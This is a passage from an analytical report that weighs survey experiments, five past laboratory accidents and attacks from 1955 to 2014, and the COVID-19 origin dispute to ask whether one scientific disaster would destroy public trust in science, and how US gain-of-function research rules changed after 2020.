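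They also suspect that distrust of corporate interests played a part, but their figures are mixed. At the highest exposure, belief that scientists are honest about who pays for their work fell by about 6 points for company scientists and about 11 for university scientists.

The loss of trust had practical consequences. By the same calculation, the most exposed people were about 15 points less likely to consider vaccines safe and about 4 points less likely to have had their children vaccinated. People can evidently keep believing in science and still reject what scientists recommend.

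The 11-point figure describes an extreme case. More than half of the sample had experienced no epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25, and the effect depended on how severe the epidemic was, not just on exposure. The effect came mainly from poorer countries and people who had learned no science beyond primary school. The estimates for richer countries are too imprecise to conclude much about the United States, Britain or Ireland.

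People also lost trust in government, not only in scientists. In a companion study by the same economists, using different surveys, the most exposed people were 5.1 points less likely to have confidence in their government and 7.2 points less likely to consider elections honest, according to *Mishandled public health and other disasters erode young people’s trust in politicians* (City St George's, 2022).

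Eichengreen and colleagues predicted that COVID-19 would reduce trust in scientists but not in science, and surveys provide a partial check. At first, trust in scientists held up better than predicted. *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that early surveys found rising trust in Germany and stable trust in the United States. Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues (2023), in *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, asked more than 2,000 British adults how their trust had changed, and found that it had risen on average but had also become more polarised. The prediction seems to fit the following years in the United States better, since confidence in scientists fell there until 2023, mainly among Republicans. However, Wellcome's worldwide figure for trust in science was also lower in 2025 than before the pandemic, which counts against the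 prediction that only trust in scientists would fall.

### How far a typical drop would go

The word "destroy" implies that trust would end up near the bottom of the scale. A simple calculation shows how far the measured effects are from that. In Wingen and colleagues' first study, people who had received no news about replication gave psychologists an average of 5.06 on the scale from 1 to 7. The largest drop in the experiments was 0.63 points:

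5.06 − 0.63 = 4.43

The result is 3.43 points above the lowest possible score and slightly above the midpoint of 4. The drop covers about 16% of the distance from the starting point to the bottom (0.63 ÷ 4.06). If every drop were this size, it would take seven to reach the bottom. The calculation also favors the immunologist, because about half of the 0.63 points came from the good news that the other group received.

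The result is similar in the epidemic study. If 76% of people trust scientists and a severe epidemic lowers that by 11 percentage points, 65% still trust them. Both losses are serious for people who depend on public support, but neither comes close to destroying trust.

### Why a real catastrophe could do more damage

Participants in Wingen and colleagues' research read a short text about statistics, answered some questions and were paid 50 or 60 cents. The replication crisis killed no one, and although it had greatly alarmed psychologists, only 4% of participants in the first study had heard of the project that made it famous. Almost everyone would hear about a laboratory leak that killed thousands of people. They would see news of it every day for months, followed by investigations, court cases and political arguments.

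The epidemic study avoids this problem because its participants lived through real outbreaks. It also suggests that trust tends to fall further after the worst epidemics. But most of these epidemics were not blamed on scientists. Discussing COVID-19, Wingen's dissertation says that trust in science is probably higher when science can help to end a crisis than when science and technology are the source of the danger. After a laboratory accident or an attack with an AI-designed virus, scientists would be both the possible cause of the outbreak and the people needed to stop it.

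Experiments also measure trust within minutes, so they cannot show whether the loss fades or grows. Mede and colleagues describe the effects of failed replications as relatively persistent. The epidemic study found differences many years after the event, but only among people who were 18 to 25 at the time. If that pattern holds, a disaster could leave one generation with a lasting distrust of scientists while older and younger people regained their trust.

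An average drop of 0.63 points could mean that everyone lost a little trust or that a minority lost nearly all of it, and the second would be harder to reverse. Confidence in scientists among American Republicans, for example, fell by 22 points between 2020 and 2021, twice the fall in trust in scientists that the epidemic study found at the highest exposure.

Experiments can also exaggerate the effect of bad news on trust, because they focus people's attention on a single piece of it and leave out everything else they know about science, including the medicines they take. In real life, many people would hear about a failure from sources they already agree with, and their existing opinions would weaken or strengthen its effect. The experiments suggest that trust is very unlikely to collapse after an ordinary failure. For an epidemic that scientists had caused, they provide at best a lower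 estimate of the damage to trust.

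## Past accidents and attacks, and what followed

Researchers cannot stage a deadly accident to test how it would affect public trust, so the closest evidence comes from past events. Five cases from before COVID-19 gave people a reason to distrust scientists or their employers. Pollsters followed only the first closely. For the other four, the best evidence is what happened to the field afterwards, which is an imperfect guide because regulators and funders can turn against a field that the public still trusts.

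### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

On 12 April 1955 American researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the government licensed it the same day. The vaccine was supposed to contain only killed poliovirus, but Cutter Laboratories, a licensed manufacturer in California, left live virus in some batches. About 120,000 contaminated doses went mainly to schoolchildren, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

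Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 resulting cases of polio and 11 deaths. Only 79 of the patients had received the injection; 105 were family contacts of vaccinated people, and 20 had caught the virus elsewhere in the community. More than three-quarters of the cases involved paralysis. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, put the number of cases above 250, and most later accounts give ten deaths.

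The authorities reacted quickly. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, when officials knew of only six cases. The next day the surgeon general set up a national surveillance programme, which began sending regular reports to state health officers on 1 May. On 7 May, after Americans had received more than four million injections, he recommended suspending all polio vaccination. From 13 May the government released new batches under stricter safety standards.

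NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956) reports answers to questions about the vaccine that the directors of a national survey added shortly before it began. The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed about 2,300 adults between June and August 1955. Only 34% blamed anyone for the delays in getting the vaccine to the public. About 12% blamed an unidentified "they", 9% the federal government, 6% Cutter or a few laboratories, and 5% drug makers in general. The report had no separate category for blaming scientists, and it listed Salk only among the miscellaneous answers.

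The question was about the delay rather than the polio cases, which may have led some people to think of officials and politicians. But more than four in ten respondents mentioned, unprompted, the vaccine's possible dangers or the need for more testing. Much of the public evidently knew about the failure and still did not hold science responsible for it.

About 17% of parents had doubts or fears about the vaccine, and only 8% seemed to lack faith in it altogether. In interviews up to 18 June, 20% of parents gave fear as their reason for not expecting a child to have the vaccine, but by late August only a small minority did. Among parents of children aged six to nine, the group most likely to be offered the vaccine in 1955, 59% of those interviewed before 17 July said a child had already had it or would have it that year, compared with 72% of those interviewed from that date on. The later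 interviews included more people from large cities, which may account for part of the rise.

In April 1955, before the accident, 84% of Americans polled by Gallup intended to get the new vaccine for their child, according to Marist Poll's *A Vaccine and a Vial*. The summer figures look lower, but some parents may have wanted the vaccine and not expected to get it while supplies were short.

By January 1957 the accident had little visible effect on public opinion of the vaccine. Just the Social Facts' blog post *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021) reports a Gallup survey from that month in which 73% to 78% of people at every level of education approved of the vaccine without reservation and no more than 2% disapproved. Far fewer had been vaccinated, from 7% of those who had not finished high school to 20% of those with some college education. The low uptake was mostly inertia,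 since 73% of the people who did not plan to get the vaccine still thought that all young adults should.

Vaccination therefore resumed within weeks, and most parents regained confidence within about three months. High coverage took longer, but by 1961 more than 85% of American children aged 5 to 14 had received all three doses, according to *Fighting through the Fear* (2023), an account of the polio campaign in the history magazine Distillations. This recovery is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the asymmetry principle, under which the accident should have outweighed the vaccine's successes for years.

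Some writers nevertheless think the Cutter incident did lasting damage to public trust. In a 2005 book, the vaccine scientist Paul Offit wrote that it "destroyed faith in the vaccine enterprise", and *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review article, traces later distrust of the drug industry to it. Polls from the 1950s do not support Offit's claim, but they could have missed damage that was local or slow to appear.

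The economists Fairley, Jones and Rosé looked for such damage in *A Vaccination Scar*, a preliminary study comparing American counties where at least one person had caught polio from a Cutter injection with counties where nobody had. Between 1968 and 1978, the affected counties were about 19 percentage points more likely to record at least one flu death among children under five, after adjusting for population and state. Deaths from measles, mumps and rubella, and from diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, did not differ significantly.

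That pattern is hard to explain by distrust of vaccines. Few American children had flu injections in those years, whereas injections against the other diseases were routine, so the effects of distrust should have appeared first in those diseases. Affected counties may also have differed in other ways, such as how crowded they were. The incident may still have caused lasting distrust in some places. *The Cutter Incident*, a project description from the National Bureau of Economic Research, sets out a better test, which compares communities that received contaminated batches with those that happened to receive safe ones.

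The consequences for the institutions were serious. The US health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) both left office that summer. In 1958 a jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay damages. *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* describes 1955 as a serious setback for research on killed polio vaccines. By 1965 Albert Sabin's live oral vaccine had mostly replaced Salk's killed vaccine in the United States, although it was also cheaper and easier to give. The oral vaccine caused about one case of polio per 2.4 million doses, and Americans used it until 2000.

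### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked one floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox. She fell ill with the disease in August 1978 and died in September. Nobody has died of it since. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. The outbreak also led indirectly to two other deaths. Her father died while in quarantine, and Henry Bedson, the virologist who ran the laboratory, took his own life.

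Health officials announced the outbreak within days and vaccinated hundreds of contacts. A government inquiry under the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a poorly maintained service duct, and criticised the laboratory's safety. The authorities prosecuted the university, but the court acquitted it after expert witnesses testified that this route was unlikely. How Parker caught the virus remains unknown.

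No poll appears to have measured British trust in scientists before and after, but the effect on the field is easier to see. Britain tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens, and laboratories around the world destroyed their smallpox virus or handed it over. By the mid-1980s, only one American and one Soviet laboratory officially held any. Most of this would probably have happened anyway, because the World Health Organization was about to declare smallpox eradicated and already wanted fewer laboratories to keep the virus, and Bedson's laboratory was due to close at the end of the year.

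The Birmingham case also fits poorly with the idea that one failure is enough. British smallpox research had already continued after a 1966 outbreak of mild smallpox that began with another photographer at the same medical school, and after a 1973 infection at a London laboratory that led to two deaths.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disease, which he controlled with medicines and a restricted diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial of a gene therapy, a treatment that adds a working copy of a faulty gene. The researchers hoped to develop it for babies with the severe form. They used a modified cold virus to carry the gene, and Gelsinger died four days after the injection. He was the first person publicly known to have died because of gene therapy.

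The death became public within weeks, but the problems with the trial took months to emerge. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had treated Gelsinger even though his blood results were outside the trial's limits and had not properly reported side effects in earlier patients. The consent form he signed left out the deaths of monkeys in related experiments. James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, also had a stake in a company that stood to gain from the research.

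Gelsinger's father at first defended the doctors and turned against them when he learned that they had withheld information. This is only one person's reaction, but it separates the effect of the concealment from the effect of the death, and no poll does that.

The FDA suspended the institute's trials, and Wilson later accepted restrictions on leading clinical research that lasted until 2010. Gene therapy research elsewhere suffered too, and this was partly deserved. When the NIH checked other trials, it found that researchers had failed to report most serious side effects promptly, breaking a rule similar to one the institute had broken. Investors and young scientists left the field, and the slump lasted longer because several children in a French trial later developed leukaemia from a different gene therapy.

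The FDA first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017, to treat a rare form of blindness. Jean Bennett's laboratory had developed it at the University of Pennsylvania, where Gelsinger died. The slump lasted most of two decades, but nobody can say how much of that time the field would have needed anyway to make the technique work.

### The anthrax letters, 2001

In September and October 2001, just after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. This is the only deliberate attack among the five cases. It is also the closest to what AI companies fear, because the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that the attacker was a scientist.

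Investigators took almost seven years to reach that conclusion publicly. They first concentrated on Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher, whom the government later exonerated and compensated. In 2008 they prepared to charge Bruce Ivins, a senior biodefence researcher at the army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, but he took his own life before they could. The case never went to trial, and in 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone did not establish where the anthrax had come from.

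If the FBI was right, a government scientist used the materials and skills of his profession to kill members of the public. That would be a strong reason to distrust biodefence research, yet federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to several billion, and more laboratories began to handle dangerous organisms. Congress also required laboratories to register the most dangerous agents they held, and the government to vet the people with access to them.

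The order of events helps to explain this. In 2001 the public saw an attack and wanted protection that only scientists could provide. By the time the FBI named Ivins, the new laboratories already existed and the fear had faded. If investigators had made an arrest in the first week, Congress might have provided less money.

### The federal laboratory mishaps of 2014

An American laboratory that tests for biological attacks caused the first of three embarrassments in the summer of 2014. In June, its staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less secure laboratories, believing that the bacteria were dead. They then found signs that some might have survived. Tom Frieden, the agency's director, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the CDC had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff as a precaution and that nobody became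 ill. He blamed the error mainly on the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff.

Within weeks, officials announced that six old vials of smallpox virus had turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and that a CDC laboratory had contaminated a flu sample with a much more dangerous strain before sending it to the Department of Agriculture. The department's scientists discovered the contamination in May and told the laboratory, but Frieden didn't hear about it until July. Medical Xpress' *CDC outlines five incidents in which deadly pathogens were mishandled* (2014) reports that the agency disclosed earlier cases at the same time, some several years old.

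Frieden apologised without much hedging. He also said that a rise in reported incidents can mean that staff have become more willing to report them. The public cannot easily tell this from a rise in carelessness, so a laboratory that becomes more open may look less safe for a while. The promised reforms did not reach every agency in time. ContagionLive's *Is the U.S. a Pandora's box of laboratory biosafety failures?* recounts that in May 2015 the Department of Defense admitted that one of its laboratories had shipped live anthrax to other laboratories.

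The largest consequence of the year's laboratory incidents fell on researchers who had not caused them. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. In its answers to researchers' questions, the government said that the incidents had led it to reconsider the risks (U.S. Government, 2014). None of the three incidents had involved a gain-of-function experiment.

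This is a clear case of spillover, though among officials rather than the public. The reaction had some logic, because if the CDC could lose track of a flu strain, a laboratory with a more dangerous one could do the same. Scientists had been arguing about such experiments since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between mammals, and the mishaps gave critics a chance to press their case.

The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. Work under government contracts stopped, and researchers with existing grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The U.S. Government (2014) intended to finish its review in less than a year, but lifted the pause only in December 2017, when it introduced a system for reviewing such projects individually. Accidents that harmed nobody had delayed work at a few laboratories by more than three years, though little changed for most virologists.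 The rules on risky research since 2020 have gone further.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Deliberate or accidental | Number harmed | Speed of disclosure | Effect on general trust | Effect on the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter, 1955 | Accidental | At least 204 cases of polio, 10 or 11 deaths | Recall when officials knew of six cases | Parents' fears faded within months | Stricter regulation, vaccination continued |
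| Birmingham, 1978 | Accidental | Two infected, one of whom died | Days, but the route is still disputed | No known poll | Almost all laboratories gave up the virus |
| Gelsinger, 1999 | Accidental, with broken rules | One death | Weeks for the death, months for the broken rules | No lasting fall visible | Long slump, then recovery |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Deliberate | Five deaths, 17 ill | Immediate for the attack, almost seven years for the suspect | No lasting fall visible | Stricter controls and far more money |
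| Federal laboratories, 2014 | Accidental | None | From days to several years | No lasting fall visible | Pause of three years in a small area |

The entries on general trust for the last three cases are based on the General Social Survey, whose results were steady. Its question is broad and isn't asked every year, so the survey would miss a small or brief dip in trust, though it would have shown a collapse.

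The fields fared very differently, and the number of people harmed does not explain why. Cutter's vaccine paralysed more than 150 people, yet the programme restarted within weeks, while the mishaps of 2014 hurt nobody and stopped some research for three years. Prompt disclosure may explain more, but it does not fit every case. It helped in 1955, and concealment clearly made things worse for Wilson and his university. However, smallpox research shrank almost to nothing even though Birmingham's officials were prompt, and biodefence flourished even though the anthrax case stayed unsolved for years.

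In all five cases, how the field fared afterwards fits whether people could see that they needed it. A trial involving well over a million children had just shown that Salk's vaccine worked, and parents feared polio. After the anthrax letters, Americans wanted protection against the next attack. By contrast, smallpox research had lost its main purpose, gene therapy had produced few clear successes by 1999, and even many virologists doubted that gain-of-function experiments were worth the risk.

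An earlier polio failure supports this explanation. In the mid-1930s two American researchers, John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie, tested rival vaccines on thousands of children. Distillations reports that ten of those who received Kolmer's caught polio and five died. Kolmer had no control group, so he could not show that his vaccine worked. At a public health meeting in 1935, other scientists denounced both men, and one called Kolmer a murderer. Work on a polio vaccine then stopped for years. Parents feared polio in 1935 too, and far fewer children were harmed than in 1955, but there was no proven vaccine to go back to.

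It is easy to find a factor that fits so few cases, so this pattern is plausible but not established. If it holds, a "screw-up" would do the most harm to institutions whose work the public finds hard to connect with any benefit.

### Handling or the times?

Perhaps the Cutter accident did little damage to public trust because it happened in 1955. Just the Social Facts reviewed The New York Times' coverage from that April to June and found that the newspaper played down the danger. When California's medical association reported that nearly all its members disapproved of how the vaccination programme had been run, the story was five sentences long. Later articles treated "the scientists" as a single group that had stepped in to fix problems the politicians had caused.

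The press was also easy on other manufacturers. Langmuir and his colleagues found strong grounds to suspect one batch from a second company, Wyeth, although laboratory tests detected no live virus in it. A modern newspaper would probably have made this a second scandal. Instead, the accident became known by Cutter's name alone, which made it easier to believe that one bad firm was the whole problem. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Offit's book, points to several causes, including a production process that the manufacturers did not fully understand.

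Parents also returned to vaccination quickly because, according to Michigan Public (2021), they shared an understanding that polio was a much greater threat than the vaccine. Few parents today have seen the diseases that vaccines prevent. As MIT's *The long history of vaccine hesitancy* notes, an American born in 1970 is now 56 and has never lived with them. If a similar accident happened now, people would fear the disease less, the press would be more critical, and it would happen in a country whose two political parties disagree about science.

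However, the times alone do not explain what happens to a field, because cases from the same period ended differently. The Gelsinger death, the anthrax letters and the 2014 mishaps all happened in the United States within 15 years, and the three fields went in different directions. The 1935 and 1955 vaccines also had opposite fates, although the press and the public were deferential in both decades.

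They better explain why the public was so calm in 1955. Officials did act quickly, and parents' fears declined as children received safe batches and no new outbreak followed, which is what good handling should achieve. But no other case has polling detailed enough to compare, so nobody can say how the same recall would have gone in 1999 or 2014. An equally prompt response today might not restore confidence by the end of the summer.

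### The accidents nobody remembers

These five cases are a biased sample because they are famous. People remember accidents that led to inquiries, lawsuits or new laws, so the list probably overstates how much a typical failure harms a field. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of lab leaks* includes many that hardly affected public debate. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Taiwan, Singapore and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. In 2019, a release of brucella bacteria in the Chinese city of Lanzhou infected more than 10,000 people, but few people outside China have heard of it. That is far more than the number of confirmed illnesses in all five famous cases combined.

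Secrecy biases the sample in the other direction, since the cases in which concealment did the most harm may have no data. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat until the 1990s. No pollster could have measured how the accident, or the lie, affected Soviet citizens' trust in science.

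None of the five events involved AI, so they don't show how the public would divide the blame between a scientist, a software company and a user. They were also small, with the deadliest killing about 11 people, while the forecasts of a human-caused epidemic concern events that kill more than 100,000.

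## The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 and its cost to research

COVID-19 is the closest recent case to the failure the immunologist warned about. It killed millions of people, and more than half of Americans think it came from a laboratory. Nobody has established that it did, AI played no part in it, and the suspected failure is an accident rather than an attack. But US officials have acted on the suspicion since 2020, so the resulting harm to research institutions can be traced.

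### Where the evidence stands

The virus SARS-CoV-2 either passed from animals to people, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, China, or escaped from a laboratory. People who suspect a leak mostly point to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

Most of the published scientific evidence favours an animal origin. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes studies in which the earliest known cases clustered around the market, and another that placed the virus and animals able to catch it in the same part of the building. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that an animal origin was the best-supported explanation, but it called the question inconclusive and said it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a leak. *COVID's origins* (Venter, Manuguerra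 and colleagues, 2026), written by 23 of the group's 27 members, summarised the findings again in the journal Nature.

The case for a leak is circumstantial, resting on the institute's location and research and on China's refusal to share data. US intelligence agencies have never agreed on it. According to ThePrint's *No direct evidence linking Covid-19 and ‘incident’ at China’s Wuhan lab*, they reported in 2023 that they had no direct evidence of a leak but could not rule out a laboratory origin. In January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged a laboratory origin more likely, but CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* notes that the agency had "low confidence" in this view and no new intelligence.

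Newly released records have not settled the matter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Document Index* (2026) lists the documents that the office published in June 2026, including a government laboratory's assessment from May 2020. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for disclosure, reports in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* that the assessment said the institute had the capabilities required for a leak of an engineered virus, but did not conclude that one had happened. The argument over what remains secret continued in late November, when a retired CIA officer disputed the office's claim that it could not release more, as Kamb (2026) reports in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*.

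Some politicians are more certain than the agencies. The White House's official web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". Ashish Jha, who favoured an animal origin while he worked at the White House, now thinks a leak is more likely, though he says nobody in the United States knows for sure. According to Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026), a definitive answer is unlikely ever to emerge. Published research gives more support to an animal origin, but a leak remains possible.

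### Belief in a laboratory origin

Americans formed their views on the virus's origin early. The table shows polls on the origin alongside Pew's figures for confidence in scientists. The first three origin polls are from YouGov, and the news site Mahoning Matters reported the fourth, which asked a very similar question.

| Year | Think a Chinese laboratory was definitely or probably the origin | Have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists |
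|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 54% | 87% |
| 2021 | 59% | 78% |
| 2023 | 66% | 73% |
| 2025 | 57% | 77% |

In 2025, only 17% of respondents thought it definitely or probably false that the virus came from a laboratory, and 25% were not sure. The gap between the parties widened between 2023 and 2025, as the share of Democrats who believed in a laboratory origin fell from 53% to 40% and the share of Republicans fell only from 85% to 81%.

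Many Americans also suspect their own government. In a poll of 1,060 likely voters, Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) found that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that US officials had helped to cover up China's role in the pandemic. Only 38% were at least somewhat familiar with gain-of-function research. Many therefore have a view on the scandal without knowing much about the science behind it.

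The suspicion extends beyond the United States. *Outsciencing the scientists* (Heyerdahl, Borzykh and colleagues, 2023) reports a December 2020 survey of 7,000 people in seven European countries. In every country, at least a third of respondents believed that someone had released the virus, by accident or on purpose.

### Whether the belief lowers trust in scientists

In the American polls, confidence in scientists fell as belief in a laboratory origin rose, and recovered a little as the belief declined. This is consistent with the suspicion having damaged trust, but people who already distrusted scientists may also have been more likely to suspect a leak, or the politics of the pandemic may have driven both.

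The levels of belief and trust are more informative than their changes over time. In May 2020, a month after confidence in scientists peaked at 87%, most Americans already thought the virus had come from a laboratory. In 2025, 57% believed in a laboratory origin and 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. These shares add up to 134%, so if both polls describe the same public, at least 34% of Americans trusted scientists while thinking that a laboratory probably caused the pandemic. The same calculation for Republicans (81% plus 65%) gives at least 46%.

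This counts against the immunologist's claim, although the comparison has limits. "Probably true" is weaker than proof, and the question is about a laboratory in China. Americans can blame a foreign government for the pandemic without thinking less of the scientists at their local university. A proven leak from an American laboratory might have affected trust in them very differently.

In the European survey, about a fifth of participants believed that someone had deliberately released the virus from a laboratory. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other differences, Heyerdahl and colleagues found that these people had 0.43 times the odds of trusting scientists (95% interval 0.37 to 0.50). If half of a comparable group trusted scientists, about 30% of those who believed this would. The figure concerns deliberate release, which is a more serious accusation than a mistake. A single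 survey also cannot show whether the belief or the distrust came first.

In written answers to the same survey, people who distrusted scientists cited scientific research about as often as those who trusted them, but questioned who counted as a scientist and argued that political and economic interests controlled research. Eichengreen and colleagues similarly found in their epidemic study that people lost trust in scientists but not in science.

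Only an experiment can show whether the belief causes distrust. *Narratives and opinion polarization* (Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues, 2024) reports one from May 2020, in which randomly chosen Americans read news extracts that blamed the pandemic on human error and scientific misconduct in a Chinese laboratory. Others read about a natural origin, and a control group read neither. The laboratory story raised the average probability that readers gave to an accident from 21% to 33%, but had no significant effect on their average opinion of science. The natural-origin story, which credited scientists with working out the virus's genetics, improved readers' average opinion of science.

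This is the closest study to a direct test of the "one screw-up" claim, and its results count against the claim. But the test was mild. The researchers measured opinion of science by asking whether scientific progress is desirable, and a person could agree that it is and still distrust virologists. Participants also read about an unproven suspicion while they were waiting for scientists to produce a vaccine. On present evidence, politics and existing distrust probably explain a good deal of the belief in a laboratory origin, and the belief itself seems to have only a small effect on trust in science.

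### Penalties for the people and organisations involved

The consequences for institutions were much larger than any measured effect on public opinion. They began with EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had used a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study bat coronaviruses and passed some of the money to the Wuhan institute. In April 2020 the NIH ended the grant, days after President Trump promised to stop the funding. A government watchdog later found that the NIH had not followed proper procedure.

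In 2023, the US health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, after the institute failed to hand over laboratory records. The department suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 barred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. The official grounds were poor monitoring and late or missing reports. The department did not find that either organisation had caused the pandemic.

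Daszak's conduct had made the suspicion worse. In early 2020 he organised a statement in The Lancet, signed by dozens of prominent scientists, that condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. His organisation paid for work at the suspected laboratory, so he had an obvious interest in the question. An article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund argues that nobody embodies the crisis of trust in science better than Daszak.

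Concealment also led to the one criminal conviction. David Morens, a former senior adviser to Anthony Fauci, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States (Etzel, 2026, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*). His offence was hiding public records about research grants and the pandemic (Miller, 2026, *Former Fauci adviser pleads guilty to concealing COVID records*), and it did not involve releasing a virus.

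Fauci refused to answer a Senate committee's questions about the origin, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. In early August the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt of Congress, and its chairman referred the case to the Department of Justice. By the end of the month the case had stalled because officials in the administration doubted it, according to Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026), which summarises a report in The Wall Street Journal.

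### US rules on gain-of-function research since 2020

The dispute then reached scientists who had no connection with Wuhan. The US government had paused funding for some gain-of-function work between 2014 and 2017, and the pandemic revived the argument over such work. When researchers at Boston University modified a coronavirus in 2022 to learn why one variant caused milder disease, news of the study caused a public row. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* (2022) notes that some experts considered the work relatively low-risk, but that federal rules left it unclear who should monitor it.

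In May 2024 the Biden administration published stricter rules for risky pathogen research. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes them to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan. The rules replaced a short list of dangerous pathogens with broader categories and gave agencies a year to prepare, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

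They had barely taken effect when President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 that told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the order also cut off risky life-science research in certain foreign countries, and violators could lose federal funding for up to five years. Some researchers who had long wanted tighter rules welcomed the order, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought its wording was broad enough to stop useful, low-risk studies.

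The number of grants the NIH stopped or delayed is unconfirmed. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists notices the agency issued in May and June 2025 about terminating or suspending such research. According to Solomon's *Fauci Fallout* (2026), the agency's director said in February 2026 that it had "paused every single project" anywhere near the line. If that is accurate, the pause was meant to cover more research than the ban.

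The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The first is that the research aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful or easier to spread. The second is that it could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious damage to farming or trade. Research that might meet both conditions may go ahead only if an independent federal panel reviews it and advises that it falls outside the ban.

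NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Research societies noticed that the government, which used to start from a limited list of pathogens, now starts from the possible consequences of the work, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A list is easy to check but misses new dangers. A test based on consequences can cover a new organism, but reviewers may apply it differently. In a Science article excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, said the possible outcomes "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

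The policy was only partly in effect in late 2026. It set deadlines of 18 October for the federal panel and 17 November for guidance for institutions, and it gives universities until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees. Whether the agencies met the autumn deadlines is unconfirmed. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the panel exist, so a project that stopped in May 2025 could have been idle for 19 months by December 2026.

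### Losses that had other causes

American biomedical research lost a great deal of money and freedom in these years, and the origin dispute caused only some of that loss. The dispute led directly to the action against EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute. It was also the main reason for the gain-of-function rules, although scientists had argued about such experiments since 2011 and some tightening might have happened anyway.

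In other cases the government used the dispute to justify measures it also wanted for other reasons. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40%, arguing in part that the agency could not prove its grants to Wuhan had played no part in a leak. It also accused the agency of wasteful spending and ideological research. Congress did not adopt the cut.

Other losses had little to do with Wuhan. In 2025 the NIH ended many grants because they dealt with subjects such as diversity and gender. That August the health department wound down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, citing doubts about how well the technology works. Anger over the pandemic may have made such decisions politically easier, but they would make sense to their supporters even if everyone agreed that the virus came from an animal.

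A new agreement on biodefence and pandemic preparedness could move up to $2 billion from the NIH to the Pentagon, according to Gounder. The motive for this more recent change is harder to judge. Universities might still receive some of the money, but from a military funder with different priorities.

In the NPR article that Michigan Public carried, Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Dartmouth, said many of her colleagues think funding cuts and tension over the pandemic's origin are already holding back research to prevent the next pandemic. She describes real losses, but her account combines the two causes. If universities attribute every cut to the lab-leak dispute, they will overestimate how much damage one suspected accident can do.

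### Openness and overreaction

Scientists have drawn two lessons from the dispute. The first is that a field can lose funding and freedom because of suspicion alone, so institutions should put prevention and openness first. A laboratory cannot easily prove that it did not cause an outbreak, especially after the evidence has disappeared. Complete records and a history of reporting small accidents are almost its only defence, and they have to exist beforehand.

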